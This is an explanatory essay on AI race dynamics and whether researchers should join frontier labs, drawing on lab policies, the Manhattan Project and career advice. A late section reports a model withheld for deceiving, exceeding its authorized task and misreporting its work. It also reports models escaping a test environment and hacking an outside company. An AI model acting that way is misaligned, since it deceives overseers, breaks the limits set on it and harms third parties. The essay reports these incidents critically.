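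These cases show that people can leave a valuable technology alone for decades, although penicillin was eventually developed. They are weaker evidence about AI, because few generals worry that an enemy will gain a military advantage by cloning people, and because several companies already have the chips and money to build AI.

Restraint gets harder to maintain as algorithms improve. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could catch up in about four and a half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since fewer people would be working on them with fewer chips. Carlsmith guesses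 that a large coalition of countries could prevent anyone from building the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

If superintelligence is possible, somebody will very likely build it eventually. But to justify hurrying, people need the much less certain claim that somebody will build it soon.

### Everyone has a worse rival

In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that year. In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI and started Anthropic, saying they would put safety first. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, says people inside the labs see the hazards and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped, according to The Next Web's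 *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Some of these people may be right about their rivals, but they can't all be. If each of three labs is 70% sure that it is the most careful, their confidence adds up to 210%, so on average they are more than twice as confident as they should be. People also see their own lab's good intentions but judge other labs by their product launches.

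A lab that is more careful than its rivals may still have little effect on the outcome. Grace argues that it is futile for the more safety-minded team to win if it can't make its AI safe enough. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote after Coxon's resignation that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. If a careful leader would lower the risk from 60% to 59% instead of 50%, the new lab in the earlier example would lower it by at most 0.3 percentage points. Bringing superintelligence forward by just two months could raise the risk by more than that.

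### What Anthropic's founders did to the pace

Critics of Anthropic say that its founders sped up the race before they started the company. At OpenAI, several of them built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. In a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao writes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued for scaling up OpenAI's models as fast as possible but delaying their release. This was meant to put OpenAI ahead of less careful competitors and give it time to make the models safe. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, when most researchers thought a few dozen chips were a lot.

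A plan to gain a lead works better if rivals don't know how to follow. But in 2020 members of the group published their scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and size. Later that year they published a paper on GPT-3. Hao reports that GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models and raised interest at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies.

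Some critics guess that all this brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, though nobody can check that figure. According to Hao, Google's leaders and Chinese investors didn't fully commit until after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. This suggests that nobody else was about to do the same thing in 2020, which counts against the founders' claim that somebody would. It also suggests that much of the rush began with a release by the people who had stayed at OpenAI. The founders' work probably sped up the race, but it is unclear by how much.

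Anthropic defends joining the race by arguing that a lab at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy each other's safeguards. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that without such a policy Anthropic itself would not have made its models as resistant to people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons.

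This is good evidence that one lab can influence the others, at least where safeguards are not too burdensome, but weaker evidence that anyone had to join the race to do so. Karnofsky says he developed and pitched the basic idea in 2023 with METR, which evaluates AI models but doesn't build them. A frontier lab did have to adopt the idea before it became credible, but an existing lab could have done that.

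### The pledge to stop

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy included a public promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company removed this promise on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to study how to make advanced AI safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, as Futurism reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

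The promise was always weaker than it sounded because it had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". A later version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund never thought a pause likely, but they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have attracted attention from the press and regulators. They add that if the problem is that no lab can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

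Karnofsky thinks the promise was doing harm. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the later thresholds, it might have had to pause for years, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it, though he doesn't think they gave in. He also believes that some companies close behind the frontier would try to overtake during a pause. Williams and Freund were hostile to the new policy at first but came to mostly support it, partly because they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

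Anthropic still promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It may resume once it no longer believes that its lead is significant. Carlsmith calls this kind of delay "burning a lead" and warns that if everyone races to get a lead to burn, nobody may have much of one. A lab that is four months ahead can burn only four months, even if it needs a year to make its model safe. As more labs join the race in order to lead responsibly, each is likely to have less time to delay.

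The case for joining a careful developer assumes that it will spend its lead on safety, but the developer now promises to do so only if the lead is large. Karnofsky, who rewrote the lab's policy, says he doesn't believe any frontier company will unilaterally slow down significantly because of such a policy. Anyone who joins the lab because they think it will stop in time is therefore relying on something he doesn't expect to happen.

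### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of scientists joining a race because they feared someone worse would win it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined because he feared a German bomb. Miller (2005), in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, quotes him explaining that only the ability to threaten retaliation could stop Germany from using such a weapon. Rotblat never imagined that the Allies would use their own bomb.

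Two things changed his mind. In March 1944, at dinner with colleagues in Los Alamos, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that he felt betrayed, since thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. He still stayed for some months because he couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, as he explains in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project long before. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

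Other scientists had joined mainly because of Germany, and Rotblat asked several of them why they stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. By Rotblat's account, all of these scientists together were a minority, and most of his colleagues were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

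Rotblat was recalling this 40 years later, and he had made the opposite choice, so he may judge those who stayed too harshly. But none of the reasons he lists for staying is that somebody worse would build the bomb. That fear had brought people to Los Alamos, and once it passed, they found other reasons to stay. Few of them could have heard Rotblat's reason for leaving, because the head of intelligence forbade him to discuss it. His colleagues were supposed to believe that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

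After Germany's defeat in May 1945 removed any remaining doubt, some scientists tried to influence what their government would do with its lead. In June, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), addressed to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. They wrote that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building the bomb so quickly. They proposed demonstrating it to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan. They warned that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race, in which other countries might need three or four years to overcome America's head start.

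James Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. A panel of scientists advising the government concluded within days that there was "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then petitioned the president with 69 colleagues. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), they asked that the United States not use atomic bombs unless it had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. They wrote that America's lead brought with it "the obligation of restraint". According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves held the petition until August, when an assistant to Stimson filed it as secret, and neither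 Stimson nor President Truman saw it. The signers' caution was common among the Chicago scientists. In a poll, only 15% wanted to use the bomb in the most effective military way, while 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition*.

The physicists' decision to join was reasonable given what they knew in the early 1940s. A German bomb was a real possibility, and an Allied one might have deterred its use. But they misjudged, or never considered, who would control the lead. The careful people did much of the building, but others decided what to do with the bomb. The leaders of a lab have more say over their models than Szilard had over the bomb, but a government can overrule them too. In June 2026 the White House invoked national security powers to force two of Anthropic's models offline, according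 to The Next Web.

The case for joining the Allied bomb project was also stronger in one way than the case for joining an AI race. An Allied bomb could deter Germany from using one because each side controlled its own weapon. If a rival builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, having built another one gives no protection.

### Professor Procrastinate

In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, even though only he is stopping himself. That would be worse than if he declined and the editor asked somebody else. The question is whether he should accept.

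Jackson and Pargetter, who defend a view called actualism, think the invited reviewer should decline, because what he ought to do now depends on what he would actually do later. Their opponents, called possibilists, think he should accept, because the best thing he can do is accept and write the review. Actualism seems to let people excuse one failing by pointing to another. Possibilism avoids that problem, but an editor who relies on it ends up without a review.

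A lab's founders are in a similar position. Suppose the world has a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe if they join the race and spend their lead on safety, 35% if they join and then race like everyone else, and 40% if they stay out. Possibilists would tell them to join and spend their lead on safety. Actualists who don't know whether the founders would do that would tell them to join only if the probability that they will is more than one-third. The history of Anthropic's pledge is evidence about that probability, and so are the reasons for dropping the pledge, since future investors and competitors will give founders the same reasons.

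The professor could also try to bind himself, for example by giving a friend £500 to keep if he misses the deadline. Anthropic's original policy looked like a similar commitment, but the company kept the power to undo it. A law or an outside regulator would be harder to undo. Karnofsky objects that binding promises go wrong when circumstances change quickly. That is a fair objection to a detailed list of safeguards, but it is less persuasive against a promise to stop rather than carry on, because a company makes that promise precisely because it expects pressure to break it.

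The puzzle concerns a person's own future conduct. It is much less controversial to plan around wrongs that other people will commit. George can't choose what the keener chemist does, so he has to treat it as part of his situation, though he may still share the blame for what the laboratory does. Employees are in the same position even with respect to their own employer. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2024 because of its pledge could not choose whether the company would keep it. The engineer needed to predict whether it would, and the company's sincerity at the time was only part of the evidence.

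### When racing makes it true

Treating a rival the way a sailor treats the weather is a mistake when the rival is watching, because a rival lab or government changes its plans according to what it expects others to do. George, or a country, should ask what the rival would do if they held back, which may differ from what it will do if they don't.

Grace illustrates this with a game. Two players each own 10 units, and building a weapon costs 1. If only one builds, that player takes everything the other has. In this ordinary arms race, building is better whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50% chance that building destroys everything both players own. A player who builds alone now loses 1 unit on average, compared with nothing if both hold back. If the other player builds, building loses 6 on average and holding back loses 10. Each player therefore wants to do what the other does. With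 these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and holding back is always better if it is above 90%. Between those values, each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

Grace says the numbers are invented, but they show how a race can start between two sides that would both rather avoid it. For example, if an American official says that China will never slow down, Chinese officials may conclude that America intends to race and fund their own labs, and the American official can then point to that funding as proof. Carlsmith makes the same point about predictions that the other side will defect, and adds that a credible willingness to cooperate can make cooperation more likely. Grace also notes that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining AI, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

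"They will do it anyway" is most likely to be true when the rival committed before anyone else moved, or has reasons that don't depend on the race. A company that doesn't believe in the danger and sees large profits will build whatever its competitors do, and Karnofsky may well be right that such companies exist. The claim is more doubtful when the rival acts mainly out of fear. It was false about Germany by late 1944, and the Allies carried on regardless. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later, in August 1949, about when Franck and colleagues had said a rival might catch up. Soviet scientists had already started work on a bomb during the war, so American restraint might only have delayed it, but nobody found out because the United States never tried the demonstration Franck and colleagues had proposed.

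Even if a rival is certain to race, racing may not be the best reply. In one of Grace's models, two developers divide their effort between safety and speed. AI without any safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts no effort into safety. If you put all of yours into it, you are certain to lose the race, but half of your work also makes the rival's AI safer. This is your best choice in the model. If getting halfway to full safety halves the danger, the chance of doom falls to 3.5%, compared with 7% if you both race. If the rival used none of your research, the chance would stay at 7% even though you had given up the race.

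### Losing to an authoritarian state

For many people, "someone worse" means the Chinese government. They worry less that it would build superintelligence carelessly than that a dictatorship with working superintelligence would gain permanent military and economic dominance. Carlsmith thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that slowing down could make this more likely.

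One of Carlsmith's examples shows how much the decision to race depends on this fear. The chance of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose that racing guarantees victory, that extinction is worth nothing, and that the value of a world in which neither rushes is halfway between the value of the country's own leadership and that of its rival's. The table shows how likely the rival must be to hold back too before holding back becomes the country's better choice.

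| Value of surviving under the rival's leadership, compared with one's own | Chance that the rival holds back must exceed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 20% |
| Three-quarters | 41% |
| Half | 63% |
| Nothing | No chance is high enough |

Someone who considers a Chinese-led world as bad as extinction should race even if China is certain to hold back, while someone who considers it half as good as an American-led one should hold back if doing so makes China fairly likely to hold back too. People who seem to disagree about whether China can be trusted may really disagree about how bad a Chinese-led world would be, and very few of them have said how bad they think it would be.

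Fear of China is a better reason to want an American lead than to start another American lab. A new lab takes researchers and chips from the others, adds to the pressure on them to hurry, and gives foreign competitors more models to copy or steal. A person who wants democracies to stay ahead could instead protect existing models from theft or help enforce the rules on chip exports, neither of which adds a competitor. Carlsmith also worries about the opposite danger, that one democratic government would use AI to gain overwhelming military power over everyone else.

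The best case for joining a frontier lab doesn't depend on the lab stopping in time. Its rivals already have plenty of money, so one more careful person will hardly speed them up. Inside the lab, that person can help show that a safeguard is affordable, and Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. If the lab is in a democracy, its lead may also keep a dictatorship from dominating the world. Anyone who makes this case can check parts of it each year, for instance by seeing whether competitors have copied the safeguards.

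One objection to this argument is that every lab can use it, and each lab that acts on it becomes the reckless rival that another lab cites to justify joining. OpenAI was founded in response to Google, and Anthropic in response to OpenAI. People who accept the argument also tend to gain money, status and interesting work by doing so, which is a reason to be suspicious when they find its premises obvious. The objection is strongest against founding a lab and weaker against working at one that already exists. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its researchers would probably go to its competitors, and the race would slow down very little. But that is partly because Anthropic helped create the race, so it doesn't show that its founders were right to start the company in 2021.

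## How should a researcher decide whether to join a frontier AI project?

A researcher who receives an offer from a frontier lab in 2026 is choosing between that job and some other one. The lab will train its next model either way. Three detailed answers come from people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic. The careers charity 80,000 Hours says it depends on the job. When software engineers ask Joe Rogero, a critic of the labs, whether to join one, he always says no. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent almost seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, mostly studying AI risk, took a job at Anthropic in November 2025 and published his reasons.

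### It depends on the job

80,000 Hours first published its review of lab jobs in June 2023. In a new version in August 2024, it said the events of the previous year had made it more worried about working for these companies. Its verdict is "it's complicated", and the answer depends on the role, the company and the person.

Some jobs are meant to reduce the danger directly, such as alignment research, writing the rules for safe releases, and protecting models from theft. 80,000 Hours thinks people can reduce risk in these jobs even if the company as a whole is making the world more dangerous. Most other jobs, including recruiting and sales as well as engineering, mainly help the company succeed and so bring powerful AI closer. 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company's leaders and structure enough to feel very good about its success. Among technical jobs,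 it thinks scaling up the largest models speeds up AI progress the most, and work on already trained models does so less. That ranking is dated, because labs have since made some of their biggest gains by training models further after the first stage.

The charity recommends judging a company by what it spends money on and which deals it signs. Employees will mostly be honest about their employer, but they work there partly because they believe in it. A lab suits someone who understands the risks, thinks independently, can afford to quit, and is less sensitive than most people to money and social pressure, though few people can judge their own sensitivity to these.

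80,000 Hours also counts career capital, the skills, contacts and reputation a job provides. One expert it quotes defends taking a capabilities job for this reason. The expert argues that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher adds only a six-thousandth to the field, while the same person might later become a leader in safety. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical work, but doesn't reject it completely. The calculation also understates the applicant's contribution. If only 300 people work on the largest training runs, joining them adds a three-hundredth, 20 times as much.

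Critics have attacked the charity for sending people to labs at all. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that even safety researchers at labs do more harm than good, because their methods make products easier to sell, managers can move them to other work, and their presence helps the lab recruit idealists and reassure politicians. Ellen also complained that the charity's job board advertised lab jobs in prompt engineering and IT support. The charity replied that even a lab job outside safety could be the best step for some readers. Another post, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, objected to advertising any job at that company.

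The charity has since moved some way towards its critics. The 80,000 Hours job board shows 95 openings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all in safety, policy or security. That is stricter than its own review, which still allows for other roles at a company one trusts. But the charity has also become more convinced that people should work on AI. In July 2026 it stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that recent progress had made work on AI look far more valuable by comparison. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page for people who already work at frontier companies, tells them that they have influence that "may disappear soon".

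### Always no

Rogero argues that labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and he thinks none of them is on track to make superhuman AI safe. Many applicants plan to do only safety research, but he believes most safety work at labs either makes further scaling possible or provides an excuse for it. One of his examples is training on people's ratings, which turned chatbots into a product.

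Rogero then answers five arguments for joining. The first is that labs do valuable alignment research. He agrees, and praises some of Anthropic's and DeepMind's work. But he argues that labs put far more effort into capabilities, will use any safety result that helps advance them, and may forbid a researcher to take an important discovery elsewhere. He doesn't expect one more researcher to improve the odds much.

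Another argument for joining is that an insider could warn the world at the critical moment, but Rogero expects labs to keep the most alarming facts among senior staff. A whistleblower also usually gets only one chance, which tempts people to wait too long, and the danger may never be obvious enough at any one moment to convince outsiders.

He is even more dismissive of the idea of steering a lab from within. A newcomer would have to gain influence, avoid adopting the company's outlook, push the company to act against its financial interests, and withstand the backlash long enough to make a difference. He thinks safety-minded people have already tried this and failed because of the company's incentives.

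Others want to join for the experience. Rogero replies that anyone good enough to get a research job at a frontier lab can probably do good research elsewhere already, and that labs offer little mentoring. Finally, some applicants say they would at least be more careful than whoever took the job instead. This argument holds only if they add little to capabilities, add something to safety, and have no better option outside the labs. Rogero wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his job. He also thinks there is plenty to do outside the labs, because many policymakers are privately worried and the public largely supports regulation. He recommends policy work, technical work on governance, or research at organizations that aren't trying to build AGI.

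These answers are strong arguments against taking a capabilities job. They are weaker against a job whose results can't easily make the next model better, such as protecting the current one from theft. The small effect of any one researcher also weakens Rogero's argument. If one more researcher barely improves a lab's safety, that researcher probably does little to speed the lab up either. He could reply that even a small amount of safety work at a lab does harm, but that reply depends on his claim that labs turn most safety work into faster progress. The claim may be true of research that makes models more obedient, but it is much harder to believe of research that shows a model is lying.

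### Working for a company that shouldn't be allowed to do this

Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write the document describing how its AI model, Claude, should think and behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he admits that this may be the wrong problem to work on, since most of the danger may come from AI that ignores its instructions, however good they are. But he thought it was worth trying, and expected to learn a lot from seeing a lab up close. He also discusses six concerns about people like him working at labs.

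He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less confident of this than he would like. Labs are well placed to set safety standards, publish evidence of danger and support regulation, and he expects Anthropic to do enough of this to outweigh its contribution to the race. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he admits in a footnote that this test leaves out what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, which is perhaps something useful. He is also wary of counting on the company to do good when that would badly damage its business. But he doesn't think his choice depends on the company's overall effect. Someone who joins a harmful organization should expect, by default, to add to the harm, but their own work may reduce it instead.

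Another objection to joining is that restraining AI development is the most urgent task, and that outsiders can do it better because labs will resist it. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but he points out that many proposals for a pause are meant to buy time for safety research, which someone has to do. He adds that a lab can help the case for restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger.

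Carlsmith mostly concedes the concern about concentration of talent. When many safety researchers work for one company, they may start to think alike, hesitate to criticize their employer, and leave the field exposed if the company goes wrong. He says he is making this problem slightly worse, but accepts that because this particular job suits him better at Anthropic than it would anywhere else.

Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to speak before he started at Anthropic. The company has to approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated. If this arrangement stops him from writing what he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is some evidence that the arrangement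 works, because it discusses at length how the world might hold back companies like his employer, but outsiders can't see what he decided not to write.

Carlsmith also worries that working at a lab will change his views. He had published many of them before joining, which makes later changes easier to notice, and he plans to keep talking to people who disagree with his colleagues. He doesn't rule out moving towards his colleagues' opinions, because they may be right.

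The last concern is that the public will take his presence at Anthropic as an endorsement, so he lists his disagreements. He seems more worried than the typical employee about AI with goals its makers didn't intend, and he might push harder for regulation. He criticizes the company's former secret agreements that stopped people from disparaging it. He doesn't intend to defend everything Anthropic does, or to object publicly every time he disagrees.

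Even with these replies, Carlsmith's job at Anthropic seems to contradict his views. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology destroys humanity's entire future, and that no private company, including Anthropic, should be in a position to impose such a risk. He reconciles this with his job by separating the rules the world should have from what a person should do while it lacks them. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would stop every company from building superintelligence until people knew far more about doing it safely, but that Anthropic would not create that world by shutting down alone. The only good justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may do so anyway, and he supports enforceable global limits that would remove this justification.

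Carlsmith also considers the objection that in a prisoner's dilemma, perhaps each player should act as it would want all similar players to act, in which case Anthropic should stop. He replies that this works only among players who reason alike. Some competitors say they would race whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic can't expect them to hold back if it does.

The position is consistent, just as someone can believe that the state should ban private armies and still serve in one as a medic until it does. But the medic ought to support the ban, and ought not to make the army much stronger. Commenters on Carlsmith's essay pressed him about supporting a ban. One asked why he hadn't signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. He said he was unsure how much public support to require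 and might still sign. Another said that many Anthropic employees seem to share his views, but the company's lobbying doesn't appear to reflect them.

His argument is weakest on whether taking part can be wrong even if it does good. He relies mainly on a strong intuition that certain people he knows, including Evan Hubinger, are right to work at Anthropic. People tend to think well of their friends' choices, and a reader who thinks taking part is enough to make someone complicit has no reason to share the intuition.

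### Should safety staff own shares?

Frontier labs pay their staff partly in shares, so an employee can lose money by reporting that a model is dangerous. If a safety evaluator owns $4 million of the company's shares and a bad test result would lower their value by 5%, reporting it would cost the evaluator $200,000. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (Scholl, 2024) proposes cash pay as a remedy.

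When Carlsmith announced his move, Scholl asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it, but he wasn't willing to turn down that much money casually. He wanted to donate some of it and also mentioned security, the freedom to fund his own projects, helping his family and perhaps raising children. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

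Another Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of their equity to charity, more firmly defended holding it. They said that money had never noticeably affected their arguments for commercially costly decisions, and thought that colleagues, status and even living in the San Francisco area distorted people's judgment far more. They also argued that refusing the shares would change little, since coworkers with similar values would still be donating fortunes that depended on the company's success. A critic answered that people often don't notice what influences them. A pledge also only partly solves the problem, because someone who has promised $2 million to a good cause still wants the shares to go up.

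Equity could make an evaluator's warning more believable, since a person who raises the alarm at their own expense is probably sincere. One participant thought this would work better inside a company, where an evaluator can tell colleagues they will all lose money. Outsiders can't easily tell what is in a lab's interest, and many suspect talk of extinction is advertising. A commenter on Scholl's post would prefer equity for this reason if every evaluator were incorruptible, but preferred cash given how AI companies actually are.

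Replacing equity with cash has practical problems. Labs may not have enough cash to do it for everyone. If only safety staff gave up equity without compensation, safety jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs and attract fewer good people. Someone replying to Scholl's proposal suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. The idea is attractive, but somebody would have to decide when AI had met those conditions.

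The case for paying people in cash instead of shares seems strongest for the few who can stop a release, including chief executives, who usually own far more shares than any evaluator. Defenders of paying in shares are probably right that friends and colleagues distort judgment more than money does, but that doesn't justify adding a financial incentive as well. An applicant who can't change how a lab pays its staff can still sell shares whenever the company allows it, disclose the ones they hold, and make plans that don't depend on the shares being worth anything.

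### The model OpenAI didn't release

Rogero's test for a lab is whether it can notice that its efforts are failing and stop, and he says every major lab fails it. OpenAI provided a partial counterexample on September 28, 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized task and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI gave up a valuable product, which people had expected to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it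 lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

The decision followed months of changes at OpenAI. Earlier in 2026, its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took a week to find out. It then paused training new models for two weeks while it improved its monitoring and isolated its test environments, Fortune (2026) reported. In August, internal tests could not rule out that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safety overview for Astra described a new alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

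Somebody had to design those tests, run them and report the results, so safety staff almost certainly mattered. It is less clear that they overruled the company's commercial interests. Customers don't want an AI agent that lies about its work, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to avoid another scandal. Suppose a candidate had thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI lets safety tests override its launches. The chance of it cancelling a model like this one might have been 80% if it does, and 40%, for business reasons, if it doesn't. The cancellation should then raise the candidate's confidence that safety tests can override launches from 50% to 67%.

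Cancelling one model also didn't take OpenAI out of the race. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before the cancellation, as Gangwar notes, so it still had new models to sell. The candidate should also consider that several senior safety employees left OpenAI in 2024, reportedly because they hadn't received the computing power the company had publicly promised them. OpenAI then dissolved their team.

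The episode shows the risk of choosing a lab by its reputation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that days before OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right, but an applicant who assumed that Anthropic would always pause first because it was founded on safety would have been wrong.

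### A decision procedure

A researcher can combine the useful parts of this advice into six steps:

1. Classify the role by asking what the lab would have less of if nobody did it.
2. Compare the job with the next-best one that is actually available.
3. List the acts you will not do, whoever asks.
4. Secure the right to speak, in writing.
5. Keep your finances in a state that allows you to leave.
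6. Write down your exit conditions before you start, and give them to someone outside the company.

A researcher decides whether to take the job by classifying the role and comparing the alternatives. The remaining steps limit the damage if that decision was wrong or the job changes. They can't turn a harmful job into a good one, because a person who could resign at any moment still does the work until they resign.

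A job title is a poor guide to what the work produces. A safety team may spend most of its time making a product more pleasant to use, so an applicant should ask what the team's last five projects were and who used the results. Jobs also change after people accept them, and 80,000 Hours has heard of labs encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for other positions during hiring.

The list of forbidden acts should therefore be specific enough to use in a meeting. "I won't remove a finding from a safety report to meet a launch date" is much harder to talk oneself out of than "I won't do anything unethical." The vaguer rule will rarely stop anyone, because few people think they are acting unethically.

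The right to speak has to continue after the researcher leaves the job. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to make departing employees sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreements existed. An applicant should ask to see the exit paperwork before signing the contract, and should have a lawyer check whether the company can take back shares from people who criticize it. The lab's response to the request is also informative. Carlsmith's arrangement shows that a lab will sometimes agree to generous terms, but he was already a well-known writer, and a new graduate may have less bargaining power.

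What people spend limits their choices more than what they earn. A recent listing on the Effective Altruism opportunities board offered $325,000 a year, or roughly $200,000 after tax, to model catastrophic risks for OpenAI. An employee who spends $90,000 a year saves enough in ten months to live for a year without work. One who buys a large house and spends $180,000 a year needs nine years to save enough for a year at that level of spending. Labs usually hand over shares gradually, which gives people who are thinking about leaving a reason to stay a little longer.

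Exit conditions protect against gradual changes in a researcher's tolerance of risk. Someone who becomes 10% more tolerant every three months will accept about three times as much risk after three years, without ever noticing a change of mind. A useful condition can be checked and has a date. For example, a researcher might resolve to leave if the lab releases a model against its safety team's advice, or if the team still lacks the computing time it was promised after a year. The researcher should give the list of conditions to someone who doesn't depend on the lab for money or friends. Every six months, that person should ask whether any condition has been met, which the researcher should be able to answer with a yes or no, without sharing confidential facts. The researcher may still decide to stay, since some conditions will turn out to be badly written, but will have to explain why to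 that person.

### A pretraining engineer

Ruth has an offer for a job making pretraining more efficient. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Her best alternative is a job at a company that uses existing AI models to read medical scans. She thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence will be catastrophic.

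How her role is classified is almost enough to decide her case. Without her work, the lab would have slightly less capable models, slightly later. If she saves 0.2% of a four-month training run, the model arrives about six hours sooner, or three hours if a replacement would have found half of the savings. 80,000 Hours would tell her to refuse unless she trusts the company enough to want it to succeed, and Rogero would tell her to refuse anyway. Carlsmith's essay helps her less than she might hope, because she can't say, as he could, that her own work would push in a good direction even if the company turned out to be harmful.

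Ruth should therefore take the job only if she believes the world is safer with this lab ahead. Otherwise, the scan-reading job is better and she can skip the remaining steps. If she does believe it, she should write down what would change her mind, such as the lab opposing a safety law that its own researchers support, and make that her most important condition for quitting.

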